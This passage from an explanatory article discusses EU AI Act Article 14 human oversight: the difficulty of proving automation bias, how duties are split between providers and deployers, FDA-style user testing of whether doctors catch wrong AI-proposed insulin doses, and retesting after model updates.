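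Langer and colleagues warn that under vague rules without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always justify its choice afterwards. Such rules could also lead small firms without a compliance department to give up on useful systems because they can't tell whether they would be breaking the law.

### Proving automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that a court could enforce the duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision is rarely enough to show that bias caused it. A recruiter who accepted a poor ranking may have been biased or may have weighed the application carefully and still got it wrong. Re-enacting the process as an experiment would usually be too slow and expensive for a court case. For now, they expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions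 reviewers received and the time stamps on their decisions. A decision made in three seconds on a 20-page file would be fairly good evidence, but a longer time would prove little, since the reviewer may have been doing something else.

Sometimes nobody can establish what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example in which ten men and ten women apply for a job, and an AI system selects four men and three women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%. The deployer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed percentage. The numbers are also so small that selecting one more woman would make the rates equal.

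Responsibility is just as hard to assign. Article 14 treats automation bias as a matter for the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions. But workload, training and tiredness also contribute to the bias, and the deployer controls those. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that each party should answer for the causes it controls, and that a warning in the manual is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also warn that a provider worried about automation bias could design the system to make reviewers reject too much, which would harm the deployer and the people affected. The pathologists who lost accuracy mainly by rejecting good advice show that excessive rejection can be a real problem.

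A provider can decide for itself that an Annex III system is not high-risk, and so not subject to Article 14, if the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Even if automation bias undermines that review, Article 14 still won't apply, although it was supposed to deal with automation bias.

These objections apply much more strongly to blaming someone for a past decision than to testing beforehand. If the right doses are known, a test can count how many wrong doses a doctor approved without establishing what the doctor was thinking. Testing can also help separate the provider's responsibilities from the hospital's. Suppose doctors catch 85% of wrong doses in the provider's test, with ordinary training and enough time, but a hospital's own doctors catch only 40% on a normal shift. The first place to look is then the hospital's staffing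 or training. If doctors do badly in both tests, the interface is a more likely cause. No such test is available for fairness in hiring, because people disagree about the right answer.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. This would let the requirements improve without a new law. They regard testing each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but expect lawmakers to find it too costly for every high-risk system.

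### What medical-device makers already test

Tests with real users are normal for medical devices. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects manufacturers to identify critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. People who represent the intended users then carry out these tasks with the final design, under realistic conditions. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each group of users, so a pump for nurses and patients would need at least 30. The manufacturer watches for mistakes, asks people why they made them, and either changes the design or justifies the remaining risk.

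For doctors using the system that proposes insulin doses, rejecting a wrong dose would clearly be a critical task. Testing this need not be expensive. If 15 doctors each judged 40 proposals and spent two minutes on each, the sessions would take 20 hours of doctors' time in total. If ten of the 40 doses were wrong, the test would produce 150 decisions about wrong doses, enough to distinguish a design that lets doctors catch 90% of them from one that lets them catch 60%. Writing believable cases and verifying the answers would take longer than the sessions. Even so, this estimate weakens the argument that experiments are too expensive, at least for products that could kill someone.

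The method was designed to find faults in how people operate a device, and it is less suited to detecting overreliance. Fifteen people are enough to reveal a common problem, since one that affects 10% of users has a 79% chance of appearing at least once. But they are too few to show that a problem is rare, because even if all 15 complete a task correctly, the true failure rate could be as high as 18%. A single session also can't reproduce the effect on users of months in which the system has nearly always been right.

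### When the AI changes after release

A pump keeps the buttons it was tested with, but a provider can replace the model behind an AI system without changing anything on the screen. Suppose an update to the insulin system reduces wrong doses from 2% to 1%. If doctors caught 80% of errors before the update, 0.4% of doses were wrong and reached patients. If the remaining errors are subtler and doctors catch only half of them, that figure rises to 0.5%. The provider's accuracy test would show an improvement even though slightly more wrong doses reached patients.

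| Part of the original test | Does it still hold after an update? |
|---|---|
| List of critical tasks | Usually, unless the system has new functions |
| Choice of representative users | Yes, if the same people use it |
| Evidence that the stop function works | Only if the update leaves that function and the equipment it controls unchanged |
| Cases with known answers | Mostly, but the set needs new cases for new kinds of error |
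| Share of errors that reviewers caught | No, if the update changes the errors or how the system presents its answers |

Article 13 requires the instructions to list any changes the provider had already planned when the system was first assessed. A provider could use that list to commit to new tests, for example whenever it adds a drug or changes how the system displays its confidence, but the article does not require this. Langer and colleagues do not specify how often to repeat experiments after updates or staff changes. AESIA recommends special attention to training when a new version brings new data or a new model. AESIA's forced-error mode would make tests fairly easy to repeat, because the provider could supply new errors with each version.

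Testing only after updates would miss a decline in the reviewers' performance, so someone also needs to repeat the test at regular intervals. Under the Act's division of duties, the deployer is better placed than the provider to repeat it, because the deployer knows who is reviewing and how much work they have.
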